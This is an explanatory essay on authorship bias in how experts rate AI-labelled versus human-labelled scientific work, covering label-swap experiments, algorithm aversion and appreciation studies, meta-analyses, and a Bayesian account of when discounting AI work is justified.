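# Bias for or against AI authorship in how experts judge scientific work

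## What authorship bias is and how an experiment isolates it

Authorship bias is the effect of people's beliefs about a work's author on how they judge the work. Researchers have looked for it for decades in how scientists treat famous and unknown colleagues, or papers from rich and poor countries. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text, can now write papers, reviews and medical answers, and experts may rate the same text higher or lower if they think an AI wrote it.

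Suppose that two groups of researchers, formed at random, rate the same scientific paper from 1 to 10. One group's copies are labeled as written by a human scientist, and the other group's as written by an AI. The first group gives the paper 6.0 on average, and the second gives it 5.4. Since the paper is the same and the groups were formed at random, the label caused the difference, provided the groups are large enough to rule out luck.

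Such a line is a *source label*, a true or false statement shown to a judge about who or what produced a piece of work. The *label effect* is the change in a judgement that the source label causes when the work stays the same. Here it is 5.4 − 6.0 = −0.6, where the minus sign means a penalty for AI. The *text effect* is the change that the work causes when the label stays the same. The −0.6 doesn't show that the readers were unfair, since someone with good evidence that AI papers contain more errors may reasonably expect less of one before reading it.

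Experiments of this kind are older than LLMs. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020) reviews one by Harris and colleagues in which 347 clinicians in England rated four research abstracts twice, a month apart. Between the two ratings, the experimenters secretly switched the authors' stated institutions between rich and poor countries. On scales from 0 to 100, the clinicians rated the same abstract 4.5 points higher for relevance to their practice when it seemed to come from a rich country, and about 3 points higher for whether they would recommend it to a colleague. The gap for strength of evidence was 1.35 points, which the experimenters could not distinguish from zero. The size of a label effect therefore depends on the question readers are asked, even when the texts and readers stay the same.

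### Peer review, rating scales and kinds of AI work

Many of the judgements at issue come from peer review, in which researchers read a colleague's paper and advise a journal or conference whether to publish it. In single-blind review, reviewers know who the authors are, but authors do not know who reviewed their work. Double-blind review also hides the authors' names from the reviewers. Studying AI authorship requires a slightly different distinction, between a *blind evaluation*, in which judges receive no information about who or what produced the work, and a *labelled evaluation*, in which they see a source label. A double-blind review can still be labelled for AI, because the paper may contain an *AI-use statement*, the passage where authors say what they used AI for.

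Some conferences ask reviewers only to accept or reject. Others offer a few steps from strong reject to strong accept, and survey experiments often use sliders. To compare results across these scales, researchers use Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the ratings spread. If ratings on the ten-point scale above had a standard deviation of 2 points, the label effect of −0.6 would be a *d* of −0.3, which is fairly small by the usual conventions.

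"AI work" is also a loose phrase. An AI may edit the grammar of a human draft, write the first draft from a scientist's results, run the experiments, or do everything from the idea to the finished manuscript. Readers care about these differences. In *Label Over Logic* (2026), an experiment on how people judge fallacies in written comments, participants ranked a human source first, then a human with AI help, then an AI with human help, then an AI alone. Some took "AI + human" to mean that the AI wrote the comment and a person checked it. An experiment that measures a penalty for the words "written by AI" therefore doesn't show that the same penalty applies to a paper whose authors used an LLM to tidy their English.

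### The precedent of author names

The best-known experiment on authorship bias in peer review concerns human names. WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining, had always used single-blind review. To decide whether to change that, two of the 2017 chairs ran an experiment on their own reviewers. They split the committee at random into two halves and showed only one half the authors' names and affiliations (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017, *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*). Each of 500 papers went to two reviewers from each half.

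The article reports 974 double-blind and 983 single-blind reviewers, and later papers repeat those figures. They are almost certainly counts of reviews, not people. The same article says there were 121 people in each pool. It also says 453 papers received four reviews each and the other 47 received three, which makes 1,953 reviews, close to the 1,957 you get by adding the two figures.

Tomkins and his co-authors then estimated how likely a single-blind reviewer was to give a paper a positive score, controlling for its quality as measured by the average score from double-blind reviewers. When reviewers could see where a paper came from, one from a top 50 university had 1.58 times the odds of a positive score (p = 0.012). That would raise a one-in-five chance to about 28 per cent. The odds multiplier was 1.63 for papers by famous authors and 2.10 for papers from four large technology companies.

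The 1.58 is not quite a label effect, because the names were true. Papers from top universities may really be better on average, so the result depends on how well the experimenters allowed for quality. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, found a serious weakness in that adjustment. Two double-blind reviewers of the same WSDM paper agreed only loosely (their scores had a correlation of 0.38), so the average of two such scores is a noisy measure of quality. If nobody were biased and top universities did send better papers, their papers would still be a little better than others with equal blind scores, because the blind scores miss part of the difference. Single-blind reviewers would notice that extra quality, and it would appear in the statistical model as an effect of the university's name. In simulations with no bias, a test that should raise a false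 alarm 5 per cent of the time could do so at least half the time.

Bidding adds a further problem, because WSDM reviewers bid for the papers they want to read and the single-blind half saw authors' names while bidding. They bid for fewer papers than the double-blind half (19.9 on average, against 24.9) and favoured those from top institutions. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge that a given paper's single-blind and double-blind reviewers were therefore not alike. Stelmakh and his co-authors argue that the experiment could have found bias where there was none, but they do not claim that the bias is absent.

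Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021), in *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, ran a cleaner test and found a much smaller effect. They sent abstracts to 4,147 scientists in six disciplines and assigned the authors' affiliations at random, so that true quality could not differ between conditions. Across the disciplines, any effect on the overall rating lay between about −0.10 and 0.11 standard deviations. But each scientist was answering an online survey about a single abstract, with no conference place at stake. Evidence from a real conference suggests that prestige does affect scores. *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias* (2021) covers 5,027 submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, where the scores of the most prestigious authors fell after a switch to double-blind review in 2018. Because this compares different years, other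 changes may have contributed to the fall. Some prestige bias in full conference review therefore seems likely, but 1.58 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

The WSDM chairs did not put false names on the papers because they had adopted two rules beforehand, which they give in the longer account, *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017). A paper's chance of acceptance must not depend on the experiment, and the experimenters must not lie to anyone. These rules are sensible for a conference whose decisions affect careers, but together they exclude false names, the design that would best isolate a label effect. Experimenters who want to use false labels mostly have to work with surveys and invented conferences.

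### Crossing true source with stated source

That design has four conditions. The experimenter shows each kind of text, human-written and AI-written, to some readers under a human label and to others under an AI label, so half of the labels are false. Statisticians call this a 2 × 2 design because it crosses two factors, the true source and the stated source, with two values each.

Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, point out that an experimenter who changes only the label learns nothing about how AI work and human work differ, while one who changes only the work does not control what viewers believe about its origin. They varied both, showing 30 viewers photographs of real people and AI-made faces under true and false labels while recording their brain activity. Brain responses differed with the label but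 not between real and AI-made faces. False labels also produced a stronger response of a kind that researchers associate with re-evaluating what one sees.

The following invented ratings extend the example of the paper with two readerships.

| | Human label | AI label | Change due to label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 6.0 | 5.4 | −0.6 |
| AI text | 6.3 | 5.5 | −0.8 |
| Change due to text | +0.3 | +0.1 | |

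Write R(text, label) for the average rating in a cell, with H for human and A for AI. R(H, A) is then the rating of the human text under an AI label, 5.4. The three quantities of interest are:

Label effect = ½ × { [R(H, A) − R(H, H)] + [R(A, A) − R(A, H)] }

Text effect = ½ × { [R(A, H) − R(H, H)] + [R(A, A) − R(H, A)] }

Interaction = [R(A, A) − R(A, H)] − [R(H, A) − R(H, H)]

The label effect is the average of −0.6 and −0.8, which is −0.7. The text effect is the average of +0.3 and +0.1, which is +0.2, so readers slightly prefer the AI text. The interaction is −0.8 − (−0.6) = −0.2, which means that the AI label lowers the score of the AI text slightly more than that of the human text. One possible reason is that readers who see the label look for the faults they expect from a machine, and find more of them in a machine's text. The averages cannot show whether this explanation is right,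 or whether the label helped anyone tell sound work from flawed work.

Suppose an experimenter uses only true labels, comparing human text under a human label with AI text under an AI label. The ratings are 6.0 and 5.5, so the AI seems to be 0.5 behind. Another experimenter puts a human label on everything, gets 6.0 and 6.3, and finds the AI 0.3 ahead. Both calculations are correct. Adding the first two formulas cancels most of the terms and leaves R(A, A) − R(H, H), so a comparison under true labels always equals the label effect plus the text effect. Here the sum is −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, which is negative because the penalty for the AI label is larger than the advantage of the AI text.

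Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, gave 556 people pairs of short passages, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one by the LLM GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given literary style. People chose the AI passage 55.3 per cent of the time without labels, 47.8 per cent with true labels, and 61.5 per cent with swapped labels. The true-label figure alone would suggest that the two writers were about level. The average of the true-label and swapped-label figures is 54.7 per cent, very close to the blind result, as expected if swapping the labels cancels their effect. Judging literary style is very different from judging whether an argument is sound, and readers may rely on a label more when they have no firm standard to judge by.

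The 2 × 2 design cannot show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Adding a condition with no label can help. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), participants read the same AI-written policy message attributed to an expert AI, attributed to a human expert, or without a label. But the unlabeled condition is not neutral either, since people may assume a human author, and participants in *Label Over Logic* ranked "no disclosure" below every stated source, including AI.

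Some "2 × 2" experiments cross different factors. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, gave people human-written or AI-generated abstracts to edit, and either disclosed the true source or did not. This design measures how honest disclosure affects the way people treat each kind of text, but not how they would treat an AI abstract they firmly believed a human had written.

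### What spoils these experiments

All of this assumes that readers believe the label, and often they do not. In *Label Over Logic*, some participants who saw a human label suspected an AI because the comments were too polished or generic. Others who saw an AI label inferred a human from typos and emotional language. In the invented example, suppose that a quarter of the readers who see the AI text under a human label recognise its style and rate it as they would under an AI label. The average in that cell drops from 6.3 to 6.1, the label effect shrinks from −0.7 to −0.6, the text effect halves to +0.1, and the interaction vanishes, although no reader's attitude to AI has changed. Experimenters can limit the problem by asking participants at the end who they think wrote the text, but discarding the doubters is risky because they may be the most attentive readers.

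Participants may also guess what the experiment is about and give the answers they think the researcher wants, which psychologists call a demand effect. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), people read a text and rated its author, learned what percentage of it an AI had supposedly generated or edited, and then answered the same questions again. This design made the experiment's purpose very easy to guess. The month's gap in the clinicians' experiment hid its purpose much better.

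Experimenter demand probably matters less than critics of surveys tend to suppose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately hinted at the desired answer in 11 standard economic tasks, and their bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations. In *Demand effects in survey experiments*, which involved more than 12,000 participants, researchers told some people the purpose outright and the results did not change. Still, 0.13 is just outside the range of −0.10 to 0.11 that Nielsen and colleagues give for prestige effects on the overall rating of an abstract, so it is not negligible in a study looking for a small bias. Experts with strong views on whether AI should write papers may also have motives that people doing economic tasks lack.

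Whether works are shown side by side or separately can change the result. In *Bias against AI art can enhance perceptions of human creativity*, Horton, White and Iyengar (2023) first had each participant rate 28 images, half labelled as AI-made and half as human-made. The AI label lowered ratings on every question, even on how bright and colourful the pictures were. When each participant saw only one kind of label, the penalty persisted for skill and price but mostly disappeared for the visual qualities. A later experiment showed that a painting labelled as human-made earned higher ratings when it followed one labelled as AI-made than when it followed another labelled as human-made. The contrast raised the rating of the human-labelled work, so that rating is not a fixed baseline in a mixed set. Both formats are valid because they match different situations. A reviewer with a batch of papers,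 only some of which carry AI-use statements, is in something like the mixed situation, while a doctor reading a single AI report is closer to the separate one.

Small samples are a particular problem because the effects are modest. Nielsen and colleagues calculated that they needed 429 scientists in each discipline to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.30. Detecting an effect half as large takes about four times as many people. Interactions need even larger samples. With equal groups, the estimate of the interaction has twice the margin of error of the estimate of the label effect, and in the invented example the interaction is also three and a half times smaller. Estimating it with the same relative precision as the label effect would take 49 times as many readers, so a report of "no significant interaction" from a few dozen people is very weak evidence that there is none.

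The number of texts matters as much as the number of readers. Before the experiment on English clinicians, the same team tested 899 public health professors in the United States. Only one of the four abstracts produced an effect, according to Nielsen and colleagues. An experiment that used only that abstract would have seemed to show clear bias.

Finally, most of these readers are not the experts whose judgement is being studied here. Horton and colleagues studied lay audiences, who cannot check a proof or spot a bad control group and so may have little besides the label to go on. Expertise can even reverse a result. The 297 people who edited abstracts for Hazra and colleagues came from a website that pays participants, and although all had a background in computer science, most were students. When they did not know the source, they changed AI-generated abstracts less than human-written ones,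 but those with a PhD edited the AI text more extensively. Even testing only working scientists does not settle the matter if a careless answer has no consequences for them. Nielsen and colleagues allow that status effects could be larger in real reviewing, where more is at stake.

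## Why people discount or favour machine judgement

The first machines that psychologists compared with experts were simple formulas. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of predicting, for example, how a student will do at university or whether a prisoner will break parole. He looked at clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the facts of a case in their head, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the facts in a fixed way. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, report that Meehl reviewed 20 studies and found the formulas did better. In 2000 Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour, and the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

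Meehl's experts did not believe it, and for a long time the evidence that people distrust formulas consisted mostly of anecdotes like this one. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) trace the idea to the discussion section of Meehl's book and note that decades passed before anyone tested it. Tests have since found both *algorithm aversion*, which means giving less weight to a machine's judgement than to an equally good human one, and *algorithm appreciation*, which means giving it more.

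### Watching a model make mistakes

Dietvorst and his co-authors ran five experiments with a total of 2,367 people. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They received eight facts about each real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted that person's percentile rank among classmates. The experimenters had built a statistical model from the same data and told participants that thoughtful analysts had put it together.

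Participants were then randomly assigned to four groups. One group saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another made 15 predictions of their own and learned how far off they were. A third group did both, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then had ten more applicants to predict, with a dollar for each prediction within five percentile points of the true result. Before starting, they had to choose whether to be paid for the model's ten predictions or their own.

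Betting on the model would have earned people $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own predictions. Yet people who had seen how the model performed chose it less often than those who had not. Seeing their own larger errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. The same pattern appeared in a second task, ranking American states by their number of departing airline passengers, even though people's errors there were almost twice as large as the model's.

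Across the five experiments, 83 per cent of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet the group as a whole still bet on it less than people who had never seen it perform. Among only those who saw it do better, the gap is clear in three of the four experiments that allow the comparison. In the fourth it could be due to chance (p = 0.11), but the gap appeared again in a larger repeat of that experiment.

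The shift was not always large. In that larger repeat, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to get a state exactly right, 55 per cent of those who had seen it perform bet on it, compared with 63 per cent of those who had not.

People in the first experiment had reason to think less of the model after watching it, but they were wrong to rate themselves above it. Those who had not seen the model at work guessed that it would land within five points about 47 per cent of the time. Those who had watched only the model guessed 28 per cent, which was closer to the true figure of about 18 per cent implied by the average bonus of $1.78 out of a possible $10. However, the same group guessed 33 per cent for themselves, when people's true figure was about 14.

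### Weight of advice

Logg and colleagues measured something different, which was how far people move towards a piece of advice when only its stated source varies. A participant makes an estimate, receives advice and then gives a final estimate. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance to the advice that the person travels:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

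Suppose you guess from a photograph that a man weighs 143 pounds, then learn that an algorithm estimated 163 and change your answer to 152. You have moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the algorithm's estimate, so the weight of advice is 9/20, or 0.45. It would be 0 if you ignored the advice and 1 if you adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice matches your first guess, because the denominator is zero.

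In Logg and colleagues' first experiment, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph. All of them received the same advice of 163 pounds, one pound below his actual weight. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice supposedly came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it supposedly came from other people. The figures were 0.37 and 0.21 for predictions of pop songs' chart positions, and 0.38 and 0.26 even when people guessed how much a stranger would like a potential date. Logg and colleagues also showed the dating experiment to 119 academic researchers, many of them recruited through a mailing list for specialists in judgement and decision making, and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to give the algorithm's advice less weight than advice from other people.

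Both labels were true, because the advice was always an average of earlier participants' answers and averaging is a simple algorithm. But participants who read "algorithm" may well have pictured something more sophisticated than an average, which may explain some of the extra weight they gave the advice.

People can favour an algorithm and still use it too little. In a further experiment, 671 people received advice either from one randomly chosen person or from an algorithm that drew on the estimates of 314 people. They gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. It is usually best to average a single stranger's guess with your own, which gives it a weight of 0.5. The pooled guess of 314 people should get nearly all the weight. Participants therefore underweighted the person's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

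The two papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants never learned how accurate the algorithm was, and Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had not seen the model perform either preferred it or were about evenly split, depending on the group. Logg and colleagues reran that part of the airline experiment with 403 people. Of those choosing between the model and themselves, 66 per cent chose the model, and of those choosing between the model and another participant, 88 per cent did. Most scientists who read an AI-written paper today have probably already seen an AI make a mistake, so their situation probably resembles that of the participants who had seen the model perform.

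### Security professionals

One of Logg's experiments compared 70 professionals in American national security, who had relevant expertise, with 301 online participants on four questions. One question used the photograph again. For the other three, participants estimated the probabilities that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017.

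The online participants again gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from people. The professionals gave little weight to either, which looks more like confidence in their own judgement than algorithm aversion. Physicians may discount advice labelled as AI for the same reason.

Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' stubbornness made them less accurate, since the online participants did better when both groups had the algorithm's advice. But this rests on three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving a 12 per cent chance of sanctions that were imposed on 29 December 2016. The professionals also averaged only 3.7 when rating how often they made forecasts at work, on a scale from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day). The experiment is decent evidence that professionals hold on to their own opinions more firmly than lay people do,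 but much weaker evidence that this is a mistake.

### The proposed causes and their tests

Dietvorst and colleagues think that people forgive a mistake by a human more readily than the same mistake by a machine. In their first experiment, confidence in the model was about 3.1 on a five-point scale among people who had not seen it perform and 2.6 among people who had. Participants' confidence in their own predictions hardly changed. The experimenters also found that every group thought the model more likely than the human to be exactly right, so people were not holding out for a perfect answer that they thought only a human could give.

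Another of their measures gives less support to the idea that people tolerate errors less from machines than from humans. In the large airline experiment, people who had seen no predictions expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and those who had seen only the model's predictions expected 15. Expectations of human forecasters also halved, from 17 states to 8, among people who had only made their own forecasts. (The model actually got 6 right, and people got 2.) By this measure, seeing errors lowered expectations of humans and of the model by about the same proportion. Logg and colleagues also cite older experiments by Dijkstra in which people agreed more with an argument from an "expert system" than with the same argument from a human, and still did so after seeing the system err. Intolerance of machine error therefore explains some forecasting results well, but it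 does not apply in every case.

Overconfidence has firmer support. In one experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues varied how close a prediction had to be to earn money. When being within 20 percentile points was enough, participants became more confident in themselves, though no less confident in the model, and fewer of them bet on it. Logg's rerun of the airline task is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned to choose between the algorithm and either a stranger or themselves. The algorithm was chosen by 88 per cent when the alternative was a stranger and 66 per cent when it was themselves. Overconfidence should matter less in peer review than in diagnosis, because a doctor may already have an answer that competes with the AI's, while a scientist reviewing an AI-written paper usually does not.

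Some people believe that certain tasks need human judgement. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred their friends' recommendations of books, films and jokes to a computer's. The dating experiment seems to contradict this, but it asked people to predict someone else's answer, and a prediction can be wrong in a way that enjoying a joke cannot. Judging a scientific paper involves both kinds of question, because taste has no bearing on whether a proof is valid but partly determines whether the theorem is interesting. Learning about the machine can also change people's minds. *In praise of computation* found that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across varied settings were about equally divided. When they learned something about the algorithm, a significant number moved towards it, but many did not.

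A related worry is that a machine treats every case alike and misses what is special about an individual one. Psychologists call this uniqueness neglect. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the human forecaster with the model on a scale from 1 (model much better) to 5 (human much better). The average was about 3.5 for treating each student individually, which favours the human, and about 2.9 for treating each state individually, which is close to even. The experimenters did not show that these beliefs influenced anyone's choice.

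Participants also thought that people learn from mistakes better than the model does. That was a reasonable view of a fixed formula with eight inputs. It is less obviously true of an LLM, which can read an entire application and revise its answer when someone points out an error. Some of the reasons people had for distrusting algorithms in 2015 are therefore weaker now, though people may still distrust them as much.

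### Favouring humans without disliking AI

People might also value work more when they know a human did it, without having anything against AI. Zhang and Gosline tested this with advertisements and campaign messages. Ten professionals from a large consulting firm wrote some of the texts alone, and GPT-4 wrote others alone. For the rest, either the professional or GPT-4 produced the final version after seeing the other's draft. Zhang and Gosline split 1,203 online readers into three groups. The first knew nothing about where the texts came from, the second knew about the four methods but not which one had produced each text, and the third knew which method had produced each text.

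Readers who didn't know who had written the texts preferred those GPT-4 had written or finalised. When readers knew that a professional had written a text alone, their satisfaction with it was 0.09 points higher on a seven-point scale, and they would pay about a fifth more for it. Knowing that an AI was involved made no significant difference to either measure. Zhang and Gosline call this pattern human favouritism. Even with this advantage, the professionals' texts did no better than GPT-4's.

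The professionals' credentials may simply have impressed readers. Zhang and Gosline reject this explanation because the second group also knew about the credentials and did not rate the human texts any higher. But something is wrong with their statistics for that comparison. They report a change in satisfaction of −0.013 points and a *t* statistic (the change divided by its standard error) of −3.24. That implies a standard error of 0.004 points, which is impossibly small for about 200 people rating ten texts each. Either one of the numbers is a misprint or the analysis understates the uncertainty. If the analysis understates it, the evidence for human favouritism is weaker than the published p-values suggest.

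Whether people favour humans or dislike AI matters when each paper has to clear a fixed standard, because dislike of AI would keep out some good AI papers, while favouritism towards humans would let in some weak human ones. It makes no difference when a human's paper and an AI's paper compete for the last place at a conference, because only the gap between their ratings counts.

### What the meta-analyses add

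*A meta-analysis of the effects of AI agent implementation on customer-level outcomes* (Srinivasa Raja, Orazi and colleagues, 2026), the most recent general meta-analysis, combined 468 effects from 95 articles with 82,751 participants. On average, customers responded less favourably when firms used AI agents such as chatbots and recommendation systems. The researchers attribute this to prejudice, but an average difference does not establish that, because customers may also be reacting to past experiences with bad chatbots.

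*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) puts the average effect at *d* = −0.21, from 440 effects in 172 studies. That would be a loss of about 0.4 points on the ten-point scale used earlier for the invented paper. But the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The 95 per cent prediction interval, the range in which the true effect in a new study would probably fall, runs from −1.20 to 0.78, or from very strong aversion to strong appreciation.

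This spread is partly related to setting and time. People responded less favourably in transport and public safety than in business, and effects were smaller in more realistic experiments. Aversion shrank over the two decades studied, most clearly in judgements of performance or competence, and came close to zero in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025), a meta-analysis of 136 studies, also found a small and decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The two meta-analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

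*AI aversion or appreciation* (2025) proposes that people appreciate AI when they think it is more capable than humans at a task and that the task does not need to be tailored to the individual. Otherwise, it predicts aversion. Across 163 studies with 442 effects, the average effect was *d* = 0.27 (appreciation) when both conditions held and −0.50 (aversion) when either failed. Appreciation was stronger when participants gave opinions than when they had to act, and when each participant saw only a human or only an AI rather than both.

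This accounts fairly well for the conflict between the older papers, but some details remain unsettled. *AI aversion or appreciation* reports stronger appreciation for physical robots than for algorithms, whereas in *Not all AI is created equal* robots received the most negative responses. The theory also makes no fixed prediction about how experts will treat AI science. Readers should welcome an AI's statistical analysis if they think it is better at statistics than most humans, and discount it otherwise. If such beliefs change with AI's abilities, a label effect measured in 2023 may be a poor guide to the effect in 2026.

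### Numbers and written work

In most of the classic experiments, participants estimated numbers, such as a percentile or a man's weight. These have true values, and participants who listen to good advice get closer to them. The quality of an essay has no such value to check against, and readers who discount an AI-written essay are giving an opinion of the work itself. A person could accept an AI's estimate of a probability and still think less of an article because an AI wrote it.

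Logg and colleagues' finding on numerical advice also held in an experiment with an LLM. In *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) had students estimate how much of a partly AI-generated news article a human had written. The students relied more on advice from GPT-4 than on advice from their peers. They also relied more on linguistic experts than on peers, so they may simply have followed whichever source they thought knew more. GPT-4 is now an old model, and students might give a current one more weight.

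Readers seem to find written work slightly less credible when it is labelled as AI-written. Wang and Huang's *The Impact of Machine Authorship on News Audience Perceptions* found a small drop in credibility across 30 experiments. Kim, Lee and Park later pooled 31 studies of news articles and found that readers thought both the article and its source slightly less credible under an AI label than under a human one. The drop was larger when a human had written the article, perhaps because some readers recognised the AI-written articles even under a human label.

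A text can lose credibility without becoming less effective. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, policy messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. People may instead lose trust in the person, as when researchers disclose that they used AI.

An AI label can matter to readers of fiction without changing the average rating. In *Know Your Author* (2026), the label did not reliably change how people rated the same short stories. However, it made them think a story had taken much less time to write, and people who thought so enjoyed it less. Ratings also moved in opposite directions among readers with different attitudes to AI, which helped to cancel out the effect. The link between writing time and enjoyment is only a correlation, since the experimenters did not vary how long people thought the work had taken. Perceived writing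 time is still a plausible reason for marking down written work, but it would not apply to forecasts, because few people care how long a forecast took if it turns out to be right. Of the participants, 14 per cent could not remember who the author was supposed to be, although they had seen the label immediately before reading.

People may also respond differently when they have to act on what they read. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* describes a meta-analysis in which people who had to decide whether to follow a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated it showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was also weaker when the decision had little personal relevance. Logg's participants had to act on the advice they received and still favoured the algorithm, but they were estimating quantities,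 not choosing something like a health plan for themselves. Peer reviewers are somewhere in between, since they evaluate a paper and recommend whether to publish it, but the consequences fall mostly on other people.

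## When a lower opinion of AI work is reasonable and when it is bias

The readers in the invented experiment who took 0.6 points off a paper with an AI label may have been making a sensible inference. Reviewers rarely rerun the code or recheck the data, so they are still unsure how good a paper is after reading it. If AI papers have been worse on average, the label is evidence about the parts they did not check. Economists have a standard way to calculate how much weight to give such evidence, developed to study employers who judge applicants partly by their race or sex. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (Onuchic, 2022) presents the economist Edmund Phelps's 1972 version.

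### The Bayesian benchmark

Suppose that the true quality of papers from each source follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance τ². The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so τ² measures how much papers from the same source differ. Someone who reads a paper forms an impression of its quality, x, which equals the true quality plus a random error with variance σ². A careful expert has a small σ² and a hurried one a large σ². The best estimate of the paper's quality is a weighted average of the reader's impression and the mean for that source:

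Best estimate = (τ²x + σ²μ) / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate is Bayesian, meaning that it combines what the reader believed beforehand (μ) with new evidence (x) according to how reliable each is. Now take a human paper and an AI paper that made the same impression, and suppose the two sources differ only in their means. The terms with x cancel, which leaves:

Justified discount = (human mean − AI mean) × σ² / (τ² + σ²)

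Suppose AI papers are one point worse on average. If τ² and σ² are both 1, the justified discount is 0.5. If closer reading cuts σ² to 0.25, the discount falls to 0.2. If reading removes all doubt, the discount should be zero, however bad other AI papers are. In Horton and colleagues' experiment, viewers rated pictures with an AI label as less bright and colourful. This looked like bias because they could see the colours for themselves. If AI papers are better on average, the same formula gives them a bonus.

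Real peer review leaves considerable doubt about a paper's quality. In this model, the fraction σ²/(τ² + σ²) equals one minus the correlation between two independent reviewers' scores. At the WSDM conference that correlation was 0.38, so a single reviewer there could justifiably apply about 62 per cent of the gap between the groups. The −0.6 in the invented experiment would then be fair if AI papers were about one point worse on average. This calculation treats all disagreement between reviewers as error, but some of it probably reflects differences in taste, so 62 per cent may be too high.

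### How a fair discount turns into a bias

A discount can be too large. With τ² = σ² = 1 and a one-point gap, the reasonable discount is 0.5 points. Readers who take off 0.8 are 0.3 too harsh, and readers who take off the full point are rating the paper as if they had not read it. The reasonable discount is smaller for readers who judge the paper more precisely. It is 0.5 for a skimmer whose σ² is 1 but only 0.2 for an expert whose σ² is 0.25, so an expert who takes off 0.5 is 0.3 too harsh. Two groups can therefore show the same label effect when only one of them is biased.

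A discount can also be out of date. Suppose the gap was one point when a reviewer last read several AI papers, and better models have since cut it to 0.4. The justified discount is now 0.2, but the reviewer, reasoning correctly from old facts, still takes off 0.5. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) points out that such beliefs can last a long time where people get little feedback on their decisions. An editor who rejects AI papers unread, for example, never finds out which of them were good. A similar mistake is to judge a paper that an LLM only edited by the average quality of papers that an LLM wrote entirely.

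Finally, two people can apply the same discount in turn. Suppose human papers average 6 and AI papers 5, with τ² = σ² = 1, and a reviewer's impression of an AI paper is 6. The reviewer averages this with 5 and rates the paper 5.5. The editor, who has seen the paper's AI-use statement but not read the paper, treats the 5.5 as a raw impression and averages it with 5 to get 5.25. A human paper that made the same impression would get 6 at both stages. The discount has grown from 0.5 to 0.75 without any new information about the paper.

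An editor who averages reviewers' discounted scores can mark a paper down too much, even without adding a discount. If each reviewer correctly takes off 0.5 points for their own single reading, the average is 0.5 lower however many reviewers there are. But two independent readings contain more information than one, so together they justify a discount of only a third of a point, and four justify 0.2. It would be better for reviewers to report their impressions without a discount and for the editor to apply a single discount based on the number of readings.

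Something similar happens to job applicants. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) shows in a field experiment that racial discrimination can accumulate over several rounds of hiring.

### Mistaken beliefs and dislike

In economics, *statistical discrimination* means treating two groups differently because group membership is evidence about something the decision-maker cares about, such as how productive a worker will be. Economists contrast it with *taste-based discrimination*, which Gary Becker described in 1957. The employers in Becker's model dislike hiring Black workers and would hire fewer of them even if they knew that the workers were equally productive. A reviewer with a taste against AI would mark down an AI paper even if they were certain it was as good as a human one.

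The outdated reviewer rates AI work lower because of a belief, but the belief is wrong, so neither description fits well. Bohren, Haggag and their co-authors call this inaccurate statistical discrimination and argue that researchers often mistake it for dislike. Of the 105 empirical studies of discrimination they looked at in leading economics journals, only seven tested whether people's beliefs were wrong.

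Their own experiment shows how easy the mistake is to make. Participants acting as employers saw profiles of 20 workers who had answered a set of questions, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. They offered less to Americans than to Indians, although the Americans had done slightly better (a difference that could be due to chance). A researcher who assumed that the employers knew how well each group had done would conclude that they disliked Americans. But when asked, the employers said they expected Americans to do much worse than Indians. After learning the true averages, they made offers to ten more workers, and this time offered Americans more relative to Indians than before.

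Asking people what they believe and giving them correct information would both work for AI papers. An experimenter could tell reviewers how AI and human papers compare in blind evaluation and see whether the label effect shrinks. If it does not, dislike becomes a more likely explanation, although the reviewers may not have believed the information.

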